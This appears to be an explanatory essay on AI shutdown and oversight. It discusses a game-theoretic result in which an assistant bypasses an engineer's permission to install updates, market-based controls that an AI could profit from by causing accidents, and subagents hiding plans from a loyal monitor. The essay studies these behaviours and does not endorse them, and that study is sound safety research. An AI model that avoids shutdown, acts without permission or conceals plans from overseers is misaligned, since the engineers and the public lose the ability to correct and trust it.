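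A gap between an AI and a person can cause trouble even when they want exactly the same thing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI may then avoid shutdown just because each of them knows something the other doesn't. For example, suppose that an assistant program knows which of two software updates is ready, and an engineer knows whether it will go on a new server or an old one. All four combinations are equally likely, and both want the result with the highest value:

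| | New server | Old server |
|---|---|---|
| Update A | 3 | −1 |
| Update B | −5 | 2 |

Suppose the program always asks for permission but can't say which update it has. The engineer will refuse on new servers, where an update is worth −1 on average, and agree on old ones, where it is worth 0.5. The overall average is 0.25. If the program instead installs update A without asking, the engineer knows that every request is about update B and agrees only on old servers, which raises the average to 1. A program that fully shares the engineer's aims therefore has a reason to bypass the engineer half the time.

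If the program could name the update, they would average 1.25, and it could safely ask every time. More openness removes the problem in this example. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* also shows that some measures that seem helpful can make things worse, so designers can't assume that extra information will always make an AI more likely to accept shutdown.

Thorstad is more hopeful about what an AI might learn from people. He argues that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, so an AI that cares about the outcome has a reason to comply. This argument works only if the AI believes the person may have seen something it has missed, but the assistant program in the example would know that the engineer couldn't see which update it had.

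### Openness as a safeguard

Some researchers think safety requires more connection between the parts. In *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, Lyons and colleagues compare a misaligned AI to a cancer cell that has lost contact with the body's signals. They think people should connect AIs to the signals that already coordinate society, such as prices, instead of trying to give them the right values.

A price can make other people feel the effects of one person's problem, as when a storm makes oak more expensive and a furniture maker switches to pine. Lyons and colleagues propose markets that would do the same for harm from AI. People would set a target, AIs would trade contracts on whether society would meet it, and people would adjust their behaviour until the price indicated that the target would be met. They don't want to copy everything cells do, and they explicitly reject merging people's memories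 or identities.

Their proposal doesn't require AIs to be altruistic, which is an advantage. But a price restrains only an agent that has to pay it. Coupled cells protect each other partly because an injury to one spreads to its neighbours, whereas an AI can learn of harm it causes without suffering any of it. Traders may also be able to affect what they bet on. If a contract costs £5 and pays £100 if there is a serious accident, an AI that can cause the accident stands to gain £95 by buying the contract and doing so. Lyons and colleagues also acknowledge that cancer cells actively hide from the body. The body also relies on immune cells to find and kill such cells, so signals alone don't keep it safe.

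Ngo suggests in *Coalitional agency* that a subagent on the side of humans might gain influence because it could warn people about the others, which is closer to an immune system. Suppose the other subagents have a secret plan that is worth 10 to them if it succeeds and nothing if the loyal subagent sees it and raises the alarm. They could also accept a compromise worth 6. If the loyal subagent has a probability v of seeing the plan, the plan's expected value is 10(1 − v). When v is above 0.4, the others will prefer the compromise, so the loyal subagent can influence them without giving a warning.

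For this to work, the loyal subagent must be able to see what the others are doing, and people must be ready to listen and act. The others would be safer if it couldn't see them, so they would have a reason to hide what they do. Ngo's idea also assumes that subagents understand their situation well enough to bargain like this. He considers that plausible only for large subagents, such as a whole worldview within an AI.

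The same reasoning applies to teams of separate AIs, but it depends on how different the members are. Suppose 50 agents can all see a harmful plan, and each has an independent 5% chance of warning people about it. The chance that at least one does is about 92%. If the agents are copies of one model, they may all warn people or all stay silent, and the chance could be as low as 5%. Letting the members see into one another is therefore a much better safeguard in a varied team than in a team of copies. Copies would also find it easiest to use what they saw to carry out the plan.
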